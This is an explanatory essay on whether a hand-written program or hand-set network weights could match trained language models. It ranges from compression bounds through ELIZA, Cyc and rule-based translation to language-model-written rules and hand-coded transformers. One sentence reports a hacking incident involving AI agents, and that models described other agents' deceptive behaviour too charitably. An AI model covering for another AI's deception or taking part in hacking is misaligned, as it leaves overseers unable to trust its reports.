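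For a large language model, the training data make the bound much weaker. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical loss of around 2, which means a model can compress text to about 2.9 bits per token. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would take up 43 trillion bits. The file of weights takes up only 6.5 trillion bits, so a copy of the file is a much shorter description than the training recipe and its data.

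The loss during training gives a tighter estimate. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training code and the seed. The sender transmits the first token, using a code based on the untrained model's probabilities, and both sides then train on that token. They repeat this for each later token. By the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained weights, even though the sender never transmitted the weights.

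Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text has a million tokens, that sending it takes an average of 4 bits per token over the training run, and that the finished model could encode the same text at 3 bits per token. The transmission then takes 4 million bits, while someone who already had the finished model would need only 3 million. The extra million bits are an estimate of the information that went into the weights.

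*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this idea. It shows that the extra bits are an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, measured relative to the distribution of weights that the training algorithm tends to produce. The length of a complete program also includes the length of the learning algorithm, which *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) adds. Using an estimate of this kind, Finzi and colleagues found that when developers increase the training data in step with model size, the information in a model grows more slowly than its number of weights.

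### Why a bound does not settle the question

None of this proves that a short, readable equivalent exists. The short program behind AlphaZero's bound is its training recipe, and a person can read every line of it and still not know why the network rates one move above another. A language model's recipe includes a large body of training text, so it also fails the authorship condition.

The bounds do not rule out a short equivalent either, because they are all upper bounds. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) makes this point about the sender-and-receiver method, which is one way to compress the data and the model together but not necessarily the best. A better compressor can lower the estimate, but no general method can calculate the true description length.

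Failing to compress a file of weights is also weak evidence that it has no short description. Pseudorandom generators are short programs that expand a short key into a long string. If they work as cryptographers believe, no test that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish that string from random noise. The weights could likewise look random even if a short program could generate them.

A hand-written equivalent only has to match a model's abilities, so it could also be shorter than the shortest description of the model's weights. People can lower the upper limit on its length by building smaller models. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest in which entrants had to fit a language model's weights and training code into 16 megabytes. That is 128 million bits, about an eighth of Turing's estimate, but the contest scored models on how well they predicted web text, not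 on whether they could pass for a person.

Description length also doesn't measure running time. If the shortest program for a chatbot had to repeat the whole training run, the user would wait months for the first answer. A longer program that stores the results of training may be the only practical one.

A short program can also be very hard to find. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, far too many to try. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. Theorists have devised ways to search for the shortest program or the simplest network, but according to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), none leads directly to a practical way of training large networks. Gradient descent may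 succeed partly because it does not require the solution to be short.

### Is there a simpler grammar of meaning?

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram thinks that a short program could produce language. In *What Is ChatGPT Doing ... and Why Does It Work?* (2023), he argues that a fixed network, which makes a single pass through its layers for each token, could not write coherent text unless language were simpler than it seems. He infers that ChatGPT implicitly follows undiscovered "laws of language". If people could write these laws down, a program could do what ChatGPT does far more directly and transparently.

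Grammar is one known law of this kind, since it excludes most sequences of words, and logic is another. Wolfram proposes a "semantic grammar" that would do the same for meaning. It would have categories such as "object" and "moving" and rules such as "objects can move". It would reject "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish", which is grammatical but meaningless, and accept "The elephant traveled to the Moon", which is false but makes sense. The grammar would rest on a model of the world. For example, the model would include the rule that something that moves from A to B and then from B to C has moved from A to C.

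One of Wolfram's own experiments shows that a weight count can greatly overstate the length of a rule. He trained a small transformer to continue sequences of brackets so that every opening bracket gets a matching closing one. With about 400,000 weights and 10 million training examples, it still gave a 15% probability to a closing bracket that had nothing to close. A programmer can get this right every time by keeping a count of unclosed brackets and allowing a closing bracket only when the count is above zero.

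But we already knew the rule for brackets, whereas for English the evidence is a network of 175 billion weights. That network shows that the regularities of English fit into 175 billion weights, but they may not fit into a small rule book. Wolfram observes that the network compresses its training text rather little, since it has only slightly fewer weights than the text has words. He also admits that his computational language, after four decades of work, has no way to represent "I bought" in "I bought two pounds of apples". He plotted ChatGPT's path through its space of word meanings too, and he describes the result as "a mess".

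A semantic grammar would also be only part of the program. The program could use it to check whether a sentence makes sense, but not whether the sentence is true or answers the question. Wolfram expects that the program would also need computation and built-in knowledge. Those parts may make up most of the program.

### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram's later essay gives a reason to doubt that people will find simple rules inside a trained network. He calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to learn its outcome than to carry out every step. Very simple programs can behave like this, so an irreducible process can have a very short description even though there is no shortcut that would let a person understand or predict it.

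Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), replaced neural networks with grids of simple rules and trained them by making random changes and keeping those that did not increase the error. The grids learned simple tasks, but their inner workings looked complicated and haphazard. He concludes that training finds something that happens to serve the purpose among the enormous variety of things programs do, rather than building a mechanism step by step. He compares the result to a wall made from whatever stones were lying around, whose pattern has no explanation except that those stones were available. On this view, we should not expect a "global human-level explanation" of a trained network, and forcing training to produce understandable solutions would probably prevent it from succeeding.

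This argument doesn't rule out hand-written programs, because it concerns the solutions that training finds. A task can have one solution that nobody can follow and another that fits on a page, as the brackets task does. Wolfram himself says that a typical task has many programs that do "more or less the right thing".

A system that looks complicated may still be reducible. Even an irreducible system can contain regularities, which Wolfram calls "pockets of computational reducibility" and considers an important loophole. Physicists, for example, can describe a gas without following every molecule. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An observer without the computing power to simulate every cell can still learn to recognise the objects that form on the grid and predict how they will move. Only an examination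 of a language model's weights and activity can show whether it contains regularities that are as useful.

### Detail that does not compress

Perhaps simple rules exist but cover only a small part of what a language model needs. On this view, most of the model's content is detail about words and the world, which no one will be able to compress into a form that people can read. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording have raised a similar doubt about compressing trained networks. Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 697 bits for syntax and 12 million for word meanings supports this view, as does Li's result on obscure facts. If an institution could have been founded in any of about 500 years, specifying the right one takes around 9 bits, and no rule will remove them.

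Some of the detail can be compressed, however. Basareh and colleagues also tested facts that follow from one another. For example, if Ann is Bob's sibling, then Bob is Ann's, and a mother's parent is a grandparent. In all but the smallest sets of facts, networks needed fewer weights for these than for the same number of random facts, but only when the researchers tuned the training thoroughly. When they adjusted just two settings, the networks needed as many weights as for random facts, so they had not learned a pattern that a programmer could write in one line.

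The stronger reply is that people could inspect a hand-written equivalent piece by piece even if it were enormous, just as a reader can check any entry in an encyclopaedia that is far too long to memorise. Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, grew to tens of millions of statements in a formal language.

That reply works well for founding years but less well for the meanings of words. In Mollica and Piantadosi's example, a speaker who knows the word "accordion" may be unsure whether it covers concertinas. A program would need to represent both what the speaker knows and what the speaker is unsure of, for tens of thousands of words. Dictionaries explain meanings in ordinary English, so a program could use them only if it already understood English.

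## What hand-written language programs have achieved

The imitation psychiatrist that Block mentions was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. Each of its rules has a keyword, a pattern that cuts a sentence into pieces, and a template for the reply. In one of Weizenbaum's examples, the user types "It seems that you hate me". The keyword "you" leads to the pattern *anything, you, anything, me*, which cuts the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The template "What makes you think I [third piece] you" then gives "What makes you think I hate you". If no keyword matches, ELIZA prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or goes back to something the user typed earlier.

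The same rule turns "Nobody likes you except me" into "What makes you think I except you". ELIZA has no information about what "except" means, so the only fix is to add another pattern. Weizenbaum chose the role of a psychiatrist for ELIZA because a psychiatrist can answer almost anything with a question, without showing any knowledge of the world.

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for a doctorate at MIT around 1970, connected words to objects in a simulated world, a table with coloured blocks, pyramids, a box and an arm to move them. In the command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", grammar alone doesn't settle whether "on the block" describes where the pyramid is or where it should go. SHRDLU's parser can try "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single phrase and search the list of objects for a match. If it finds one, the destination is the box. Otherwise, the parser backs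 up, takes "the blue pyramid" alone, and treats "on the block in the box" as the destination. A planner then works out the moves, such as clearing the top of the block first.

This worked because the program had a complete and correct list of everything in its world. Nobody has such a list for the real world, and Winograd later gave up on the approach.

### Translation rules and a broad grammar

In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University publicly demonstrated a machine translation program with 250 dictionary entries and six rules. It translated the Russian phrase "velichina ugla" as "magnitude of angle". The program split "ugla" into the stem "ugl-", which its dictionary listed as "coal" or "angle", and the ending "-a", listed as "of". One rule used code numbers on the neighbouring entries to choose "angle", and another moved "of" in front of it.

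Programs often have difficulty choosing between two meanings of a word. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that no program could reliably translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader picks "playpen" because a box does not fit inside a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to expect anyone to supply a computer with all such facts.

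Rule-based translation did well where few such facts were needed. The METEO system translated Canadian weather forecasts from English into French for more than twenty years from 1977, but the same research group's system for aircraft maintenance manuals proved too expensive and ended in 1981. Rules were also used for general-purpose translation. Google's translation service ran mainly on SYSTRAN's rules until 2007, and around 2010 human judges in the annual translation competitions still ranked some rule-based systems level with statistical ones for English into German. Neural networks then outperformed both.

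The English Resource Grammar, which Dan Flickinger and other linguists have been building since the early 1990s, aims to cover English grammar in general. It has a few hundred rules and a dictionary of tens of thousands of words, each with a detailed description of how the word combines with others. In "The dog barks", the entry for "barks" requires a third-person singular subject. "The dog" is third-person singular, so the rule for joining a subject to a verb can merge the two descriptions. The program then outputs a logical formula for a barking event with a dog as its subject. In "The dogs barks", the descriptions conflict, so the program finds no analysis.

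In 2004, Timothy Baldwin and colleagues tested the grammar on the British National Corpus, a large collection of ordinary English. Its dictionary had suitable entries for every word in only 32% of the sampled sentences. The grammar found at least one analysis for 57% of those, and the correct analysis was among the results for 83% of the sentences it could analyze. It therefore produced a correct analysis for about 15% of the whole sample. Later versions do much better, partly because they can guess the properties of unknown words.

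The grammar can also produce too many analyses, sometimes thousands for a long sentence. To rank them, the system uses a statistical model fitted to sentences for which people have marked the correct analysis, so it is not entirely hand-written. Its output is only an analysis of the sentence, and answering a question would require another program with information about the world.

### Two thousand person-years of common sense

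Doug Lenat set out in 1984 to write that information down. Cyc stores it as statements in a formal logic, and Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through an example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? One of the statements that Cyc needs is "people love their children":

∀x ∀y (is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)

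In words, if x is a person and the parent of y, then x loves y. Another statement is that a daughter is her parent's child, so the person loves the daughter. Other statements are that someone who sees an event knows who did what in it, and that a first step is a significant accomplishment. People become happy when they learn that a loved one has accomplished something significant, and happy people smile. Cyc assumes that the person is *not* smiling, combines statements two at a time until it derives a contradiction, and concludes that the person is smiling. It gives the same chain of steps when asked why. Because the rule that people love their children has exceptions, the result is a strong argument, not a proof.

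Cyc's staff decided what to write by reading random pieces of text and looking for facts the writer had left unsaid. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know whose head is wet because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then made each fact as general as they could. For example, one rule about the biological classification of species replaced about a hundred million statements of the form "no moose is a mouse".

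According to Lenat's article *CYC*, the Cyc project had taken 100 person-years and produced roughly a million hand-written axioms. By 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus, it had taken 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of statements. Liu, in *Cyc*, gives 30 million rules and a cost of 200 million dollars. If these figures are right, output per person-year rose only from about 10,000 statements to 15,000, although the team had built software to help with the writing.

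Turing's plan called for 3,000 person-years of work. Cyc, which about fifty people worked on over four decades, is the closest anyone has come to trying it. Cyc does not converse like a person. Lenat and Marcus concede that its knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that it is often too slow, and that its command of English is "certainly not as good as ChatGPT". Speed was a problem from early on. Cyc's general method of logical deduction ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off and relied on some 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, such as one for balancing chemical equations.

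Cyc has had practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. But *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to Cyc's aims, calls its reception outside the company lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc and partly blames the company's secrecy. Cyc has no public scores that could be compared with a trained model's.

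### ELIZA against language models

For ELIZA there are such scores. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had 284 people play Turing's imitation game. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, and then chose which was the person. Two of the language models played both with a minimal prompt and with instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the program for the human:

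| Program | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o, a model that can write essays and fix code. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an earlier online test with a different format, in which ELIZA also did about as well as GPT-3.5 (22% and 20%), though the best GPT-4 prompt scored 49.7%.

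The game mostly measures how human a program seems in a short chat, and it tests very little of the breadth of a program's abilities. ELIZA's score therefore does not show that 200 lines of rules come close to GPT-4o in ability. Many judges who picked ELIZA did so because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the games and made small talk in 61%. GPT-4.5's score doubled with a prompt that described a persona and told it not to show much knowledge. Seeming human is a real ability, and ELIZA is clearly worse at it than the best trained models.

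### Compressing and counting text

Compression gives a stricter comparison, because a program that predicts text well can store it in less space. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks more than 200 programs by how small they can make the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The total includes the size of the decompression program, so hiding a copy of the text in it gives no advantage.

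| Program | Method | Total size, million bytes | Bits per byte of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| nncp | transformer | 107.3 | 0.86 |
| cmix | mixes many predictors | 108.2 | 0.87 |
| durilca | counts what followed recent characters | 127.8 | 1.02 |
| bzip2 | sorts the text to group similar contexts | 254.0 | 2.03 |
| gzip | replaces repeats with references | 322.6 | 2.58 |

All five programs adapt to the file as they read it. They start with a hand-written method of adapting but hardly any information about English. The decompression program for nncp is 0.6 million bytes and the one for cmix is 0.3 million, so nearly everything these programs use to predict English comes from the billion-byte file itself.

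The PAQ family of compressors shrank text further as programmers fixed less by hand. PAQ1, from 2001, averaged the predictions of several models with fixed weights and compressed a 100-million-byte sample to 22.2 million bytes. PAQ6 adjusted those weights while reading and reached 19.6 million, though it also had other improvements and used far more memory. PAQ8f replaced the adjustable average with a small neural network and reached 18.3 million. The next version, PAQ8g, added an English dictionary, supplied by people, for replacing words with short codes. This cut the compressed file by about 470,000 bytes but made the program about 770,000 bytes larger, so their combined size increased. The dictionary might have reduced the combined size on a longer text.

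Counting does surprisingly well in the ranking. The durilca file is only 19% larger than the transformer's and took less than a hundredth of the time to make. However, the benchmark favors counting, because the transformer in nncp has to learn English from scratch during compression, whereas a chatbot's weights already contain the results of training on trillions of tokens. Llama 3.1 405B would rank last by a huge margin because its weights take up 810 gigabytes. Durilca cannot hold a conversation, although ideal text compression may be equivalent to passing the Turing test, as Mahoney (2006) argued in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*.

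*Infini-gram* (Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, 2024) scaled counting up to 5 trillion tokens of text. Its program looks for the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the collection. Given "he said so long and thanks for", it might find no match for the whole phrase but forty for "so long and thanks for", and it would then predict from the words that followed in those forty places. Its top guess was the actual next token 47% of the time, which is impressive for a method with no gradient descent. Combining its predictions with those of neural models improved the neural models. On its own, the program wrote poor text, because a match on a few words can come from a passage about something else. Its content is also corpus statistics, so it fails the authorship condition.

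In 2023 a still simpler method seemed to beat a trained network at sorting texts by topic. Zhiying Jiang and colleagues used gzip to measure how similar two texts are. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, then:

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

Two texts might compress to 100 and 110 bytes separately. If they share many phrases, the joined text might compress to 140 bytes, giving a distance of (140 − 100)/110, or 0.36. If they share few, it might compress to 190 bytes, giving a distance of 0.82. The program gives a new text the topic of the labelled examples nearest to it. The paper reported higher accuracy than BERT, a trained language network, on several collections, including some in languages such as Swahili and Kinyarwanda.

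The programmer Ken Schutte then found an error in the code. The method used two neighbours, and when they disagreed, the code counted the answer as correct if either had the right topic, which in effect gave gzip two guesses to BERT's one. In one collection, the test texts were also the same as the training texts. With ordinary scoring, gzip lost most of its lead over BERT. It still did respectably for a program that contains no information about any of these languages, but it needed labelled examples for every topic.

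### Why rule-writing stalled

The usual explanation in the 1980s was the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, a phrase associated with the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. Computers could apply rules quickly, but experts and programmers could only write them slowly. The 2,000 person-years spent on Cyc fit this explanation. According to Lenat and Marcus, experiments with larger teams generally produced less in total, because the work became less coherent.

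Michael Polanyi gave a deeper reason in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." English speakers know that tea is strong and engines are powerful, and that "powerful tea" sounds odd, but few could give a rule for it. The work on Cyc supports a weaker version of the point. People could not list their common sense on demand, but when a sentence about a horse and a barn reminded them of a piece of it, they could state it easily. When Cyc was too slow at some task, the team asked human experts how they avoided such long chains of reasoning, and often used the answers to build a faster special-purpose reasoner. A lot of tacit knowledge can evidently be written down piece by piece, but there are so many pieces that labour is again the obstacle.

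Rules get harder to add as they multiply, partly because any two might conflict, and a thousand rules form 499,500 pairs. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, teachers mostly sit at work, gym teachers don't, and one particular gym teacher might while recovering from an injury. Cyc handles conflicts by dividing its statements among some 10,000 named contexts, so that Jedi can exist in *Star Wars* but not in the real world. Somebody then has to decide which context a question belongs to. A broad grammar has the same problem when it finds thousands of analyses for one long sentence. Even if every rule is correct, the program still needs some way to choose an analysis. Fitted numbers seem to help most with this choice, and the English Resource Grammar uses them for it.

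In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision made quick progress by building in human knowledge, then lost to general methods that could use more computing power. The history of translation fits this pattern well. But Sutton's claim is about which approach wins as computing gets cheaper, and he gives no reason why a large enough rule program could not exist. His claim would be true even if rule-writing had kept improving, but more slowly than the general methods.

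### The case for explicit knowledge

Lenat and Marcus accept that trained models are broader and faster than Cyc. They object that the models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct, and cannot give a sound account of where an answer came from. They cite a medical reference that ChatGPT invented, which included the names of real researchers. They also report that ChatGPT stated that Romeo commits suicide, then said there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. Cyc can list every statement behind a conclusion and the source of each one. They propose combining the two, with Cyc checking a language model's claims and the model translating English into Cyc's logic.

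Lenat died in 2023, the year the article appeared. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* renews the article's argument that language models are unreliable. The individual mistakes in the 2023 article are weak evidence about models three years newer. The idea of using language models to translate questions into logic has held up better. When Cyc's team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object, the formula looked right at first, but it had the *date* touching the object. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* shows that by 2026 models were writing whole theories in a logic language.

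Being able to inspect a program still matters to people who work with the newest models. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes how researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hacking incident involving AI agents. They sorted the agents' messages using simple text patterns, developed with the help of AI. Such patterns can be wrong, but anyone can see what they match. The researchers could have asked a language model to sort the messages directly, but METR had found that models tended to describe other agents' deceptive behaviour too charitably.

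### Rules written by language models

If human labour was the main obstacle, rule-based programs should improve sharply once a machine can write them. Several projects in 2025 and 2026 had machines write such programs. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025), Warczyński, Lango and Dušek had a language model write a Python program that turns database facts into sentences. The program's text scored better on two automatic measures than sentences the same model wrote directly.

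*LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* extends the method to a team of AI agents. One designs the program, another writes it, a third writes test cases, and a fourth works out what went wrong when a test fails. Given the facts (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) and (Chopin, birth year, 1810), the finished program should print something like "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland." A typical program groups the facts by subject, turns each group into a clause and polishes the clause into a sentence. Six language specialists checked 100 outputs each from the rules that GPT-4.1 wrote, from Llama 3.3 70B, and from a version of the BART network that the researchers had trained on human-written examples:

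| Share of outputs with | Rules by GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Trained BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major invented facts | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Minor invented facts | 0% | 7% | 22% |
| Missing facts | 6% | 6% | 25% |
| Awkward or ungrammatical text | 19% | 22% | 20% |

Lenat and Marcus had this kind of reliability in mind, and a program can achieve it on this task. The rules processed the whole test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while Llama took 6,360 seconds on a graphics card. People could also follow the code. Two software engineers needed an average of 9.6 seconds to find the line responsible for a given word, and could usually fix an omission within five minutes.

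The rules did worse where the wording had to match a particular style. On facts taken from recorded conversations, BART scored 0.94 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human wording, and the GPT-4.1 rules scored 0.31. BART had been trained on examples of the expected sentences, while the rules were written without them. On three further test sets, Llama rated its own sentences grammatical far more often than the rules' sentences, but it may have favoured its own style. Some programs also crashed on those sets because the dates were in a different format, a common kind of failure in hand-written programs.

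Sorting texts is another task for which models can write rules. Kumar and colleagues' system, CLIPPER, shows a language model up to 100 labelled examples and asks for one rule, such as a list of words that suggest spam. It then tests the rule on all the training examples. If *p* is the total weight of the examples the rule correctly catches and *q* the weight of those it catches by mistake, the rule gets this many votes, where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero:

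votes = ½ log((p + ε) ÷ (q + ε))

In CLIPPER, a language model writes rules one at a time, and the examples that earlier rules got wrong count for more when it writes the next one. On five collections of spam and reviews, with 750 training examples, CLIPPER's rules that test for particular words had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for a conventional program that searches for the same kind of rule. On five types of bank customer query, CLIPPER had an error rate of 8.0%, while RuleChef, which also uses a model to write rules, stayed above 34%. These comparisons were all with other rule learners, so they do not show how CLIPPER compares with a trained network.

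*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) compares a program-based classifier with a trained language network at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A language model wrote up to 1,000 short functions that each measure something about the text, and an automatic procedure fitted 500 decision trees to combine the measurements. The best version scored 98.8 on F1, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. RoBERTa, the trained network, scored 98.1, and Ghostbuster, a specialised detector, scored 99.0.

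Because the functions are readable, we can see why the score is so high. One of the most useful functions measures the share of quotation marks that are curly. Human-written texts in that collection used all curly or all straight ones, while AI-written texts often mixed them. Anyone could defeat such a test with a search-and-replace. A trained network may have relied on the same quirk without anyone noticing. The program as a whole is less readable than its parts, because nobody can follow 500 decision trees by eye. It is also partly fitted, as are CLIPPER's rules, since the training examples determine which rules survive and how many votes each gets.

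The same method did less well when there was a lot to learn. On chess positions, the best program matched a strong chess engine's top move 33.5% of the time after training on 200,000 positions, and training on more positions barely helped. A transformer matched it 30.3% of the time after training on 50 million positions and 58.5% after training on 500 million. This fits the pattern Sutton described, even though a machine wrote the program's features.

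So labour seems to have been the main obstacle for narrow programs. A job that once took a team of linguists months now takes a language model a few rounds of testing, and the resulting program can beat a trained network on accuracy of content. But some of the rules' quality came from what the model had learned in training. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of columns and categories in their non-text data with meaningless labels, the error rate rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

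It remains an open question whether hand-written programs can reproduce the abilities of language models across a broad range of subjects. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, the agents wrote a separate program for each subject area of the main data set, and each program was given the facts it needed. A system with the range of a chatbot would need a great many such programs, a source of facts, and a way to choose the right program for each request. None of these projects attempted the last part, which is where Cyc and the broad grammars had the most trouble.

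## Neural networks whose weights were written, not trained

Programmers can avoid training without writing rules about words by choosing the weights of a neural network themselves. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts did this in 1943, when they worked out every connection of some small networks that computed logical functions. A transformer will run with any numbers as its weights, so a person could in principle write those too, but it is hard to know what they should be.

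### Programming a transformer

In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published RASP, a small programming language in which every instruction corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. The instruction *select* chooses which positions in the text to use for each position, and *aggregate* averages the values at those positions. For example, a program can compute, at each letter, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, selects all positions up to and including the current one, and averages. For "xacx" the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

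Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. They built it so that researchers could test their tools for examining trained networks on transformers whose algorithm is known. When a program has to give every letter the same weight, for example, the attention scores have to be equal, because softmax turns equal scores into equal shares.

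Unequal scores can do more. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, describe a network, written by Claude Opus 5.5, that finds the smallest prime factor of any number below 100,000. The number 3127 reaches it as five separate characters, 0, 3, 1, 2 and 7, so the network first has to put them together. If *i* is the position of a digit, counted from 0 on the left, the attention layer gives that digit the score

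(4 − i) × ln 10

where ln 10, about 2.303, is the power to which *e* must be raised to give 10. Softmax raises *e* to each score, which turns the scores into powers of ten:

| Position *i* | Digit | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Share | Digit × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.21 | 10,000 | 10,000/11,111 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 6.91 | 1,000 | 1,000/11,111 | 3,000/11,111 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.61 | 100 | 100/11,111 | 100/11,111 |
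| 3 | 2 | 2.30 | 10 | 10/11,111 | 20/11,111 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1/11,111 | 7/11,111 |

The last column adds up to 3,127/11,111. The network multiplies this by 11,111 and has read the number.

The next layer looks for divisors. Any number below 100,000 that isn't prime has a prime factor of 316 or less, and there are 65 primes in that range. The layer has one unit for each prime *p*, which computes

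ReLU(1 + 10,000 × (cos(2πn/p) − 1))

If *p* divides *n*, then *n*/*p* is a whole number, the cosine is 1 and the unit outputs 1. For *p* = 3, the cosine is −0.5 and the sum is −14,999, which ReLU turns into zero. The factor of 10,000 takes care of near misses such as 313, which goes into 3127 about 9.99 times. There the cosine is 0.998, but the sum is still about −17. Since 3127 is 53 × 59, the units for 53 and 59 both output 1. A further step suppresses the larger prime, and the network prints 00053. (A standard feed-forward layer has no cosine, but Opus 5.5 was free to change the network's design.)

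Every constant here has a reason that a reader with school mathematics can check, and none of them came from data.

### The smallest network that can add

In AdderBoard, a contest run by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, entrants build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. The transformer must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The program that runs it must be a generic loop that would work for any other transformer, so the program cannot line up the digits or store a carry. The contest grew out of a test in which two AI coding agents trained networks for this task. One agent's network had 6,080 weights and the other's had 1,644.

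By mid-April 2026 the smallest trained entry had 62 weights and the smallest hand-coded entry had 10. Both got every test sum right. According to Papailiopoulos, hand-coded networks can be much smaller because gradient descent does not have to find them. Lehmann cites a similar case, in which a minimal network can run Conway's Game of Life exactly but networks of that size rarely learn to.

The figure of 10 makes the winning entry look slightly smaller than it is. Under the rules, a weight counts once however many times the network uses it, and fixed formulas for encoding positions don't count. The winning entry uses one such formula, which repeats every 19 positions, and reuses its few weights in several places. Much of what its author knew about addition is therefore in the network's structure, which isn't counted. The trained entries benefit from the same rules, though, so comparing them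 with the winner is fair.

Several of the hand-coded entries credit an AI system such as Codex or GPT-5.2 Pro, while others, including the smallest, list none.

### Game-playing networks written in one reply

Takehi and colleagues published their experiments on 2 November 2026. They asked GPT-6 Astra for networks that play three games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. The network has 600 inputs, which give the contents of each cell, two layers of 32 units, and six outputs for the possible moves. Astra had to write all 20,486 weights in one reply, without tools and without trying the network out. For comparison, the researchers trained networks of the same design with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. The average scores were:

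| Game | Written by Astra | Trained, 100 million steps | Trained, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |

Astra's network far outscored the trained network on Breakout, but the trained network was probably a weak opponent. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 679 that other researchers reported with well-tuned PPO, although their set-up may have differed. Astra's network plays Breakout well, but its score is not evidence that writing weights works better than training them.

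Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment in a three-day sprint. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 on Breakout. Compared with the earlier experiment, Astra did slightly better on Asterix, averaging 66, but only half as well on Seaquest.

Astra might have remembered a Breakout network from its training data, so the researchers also asked it to write networks for two altered games, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. The new networks averaged 515 on both. A network that Astra had written for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them, so recall of an existing network can't explain the new networks' scores.

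For the board game Go, on a small 9 × 9 board, Astra wrote a network of 1.5 million weights with the help of Python. It designed the network to track, for example, how many empty points surround each group of stones and which groups are about to be captured. Maier gives the results for two conditions. In one, Astra could not run the network at all. In the other it had 50 test passes, in which it could run the network and correct the weights:

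| Opponent | Games won, no test passes | Games won, 50 test passes |
|---|---|---|
| Two small trained networks | 54–55% | 81–84% |
| Trained network of the same size, after 20.5 million games | 26–43% | 70–79% |

The test passes seem to have made a large difference. But Astra wrote only one network for each condition, so some of the gap could be luck. None of the opponents was an established Go program.

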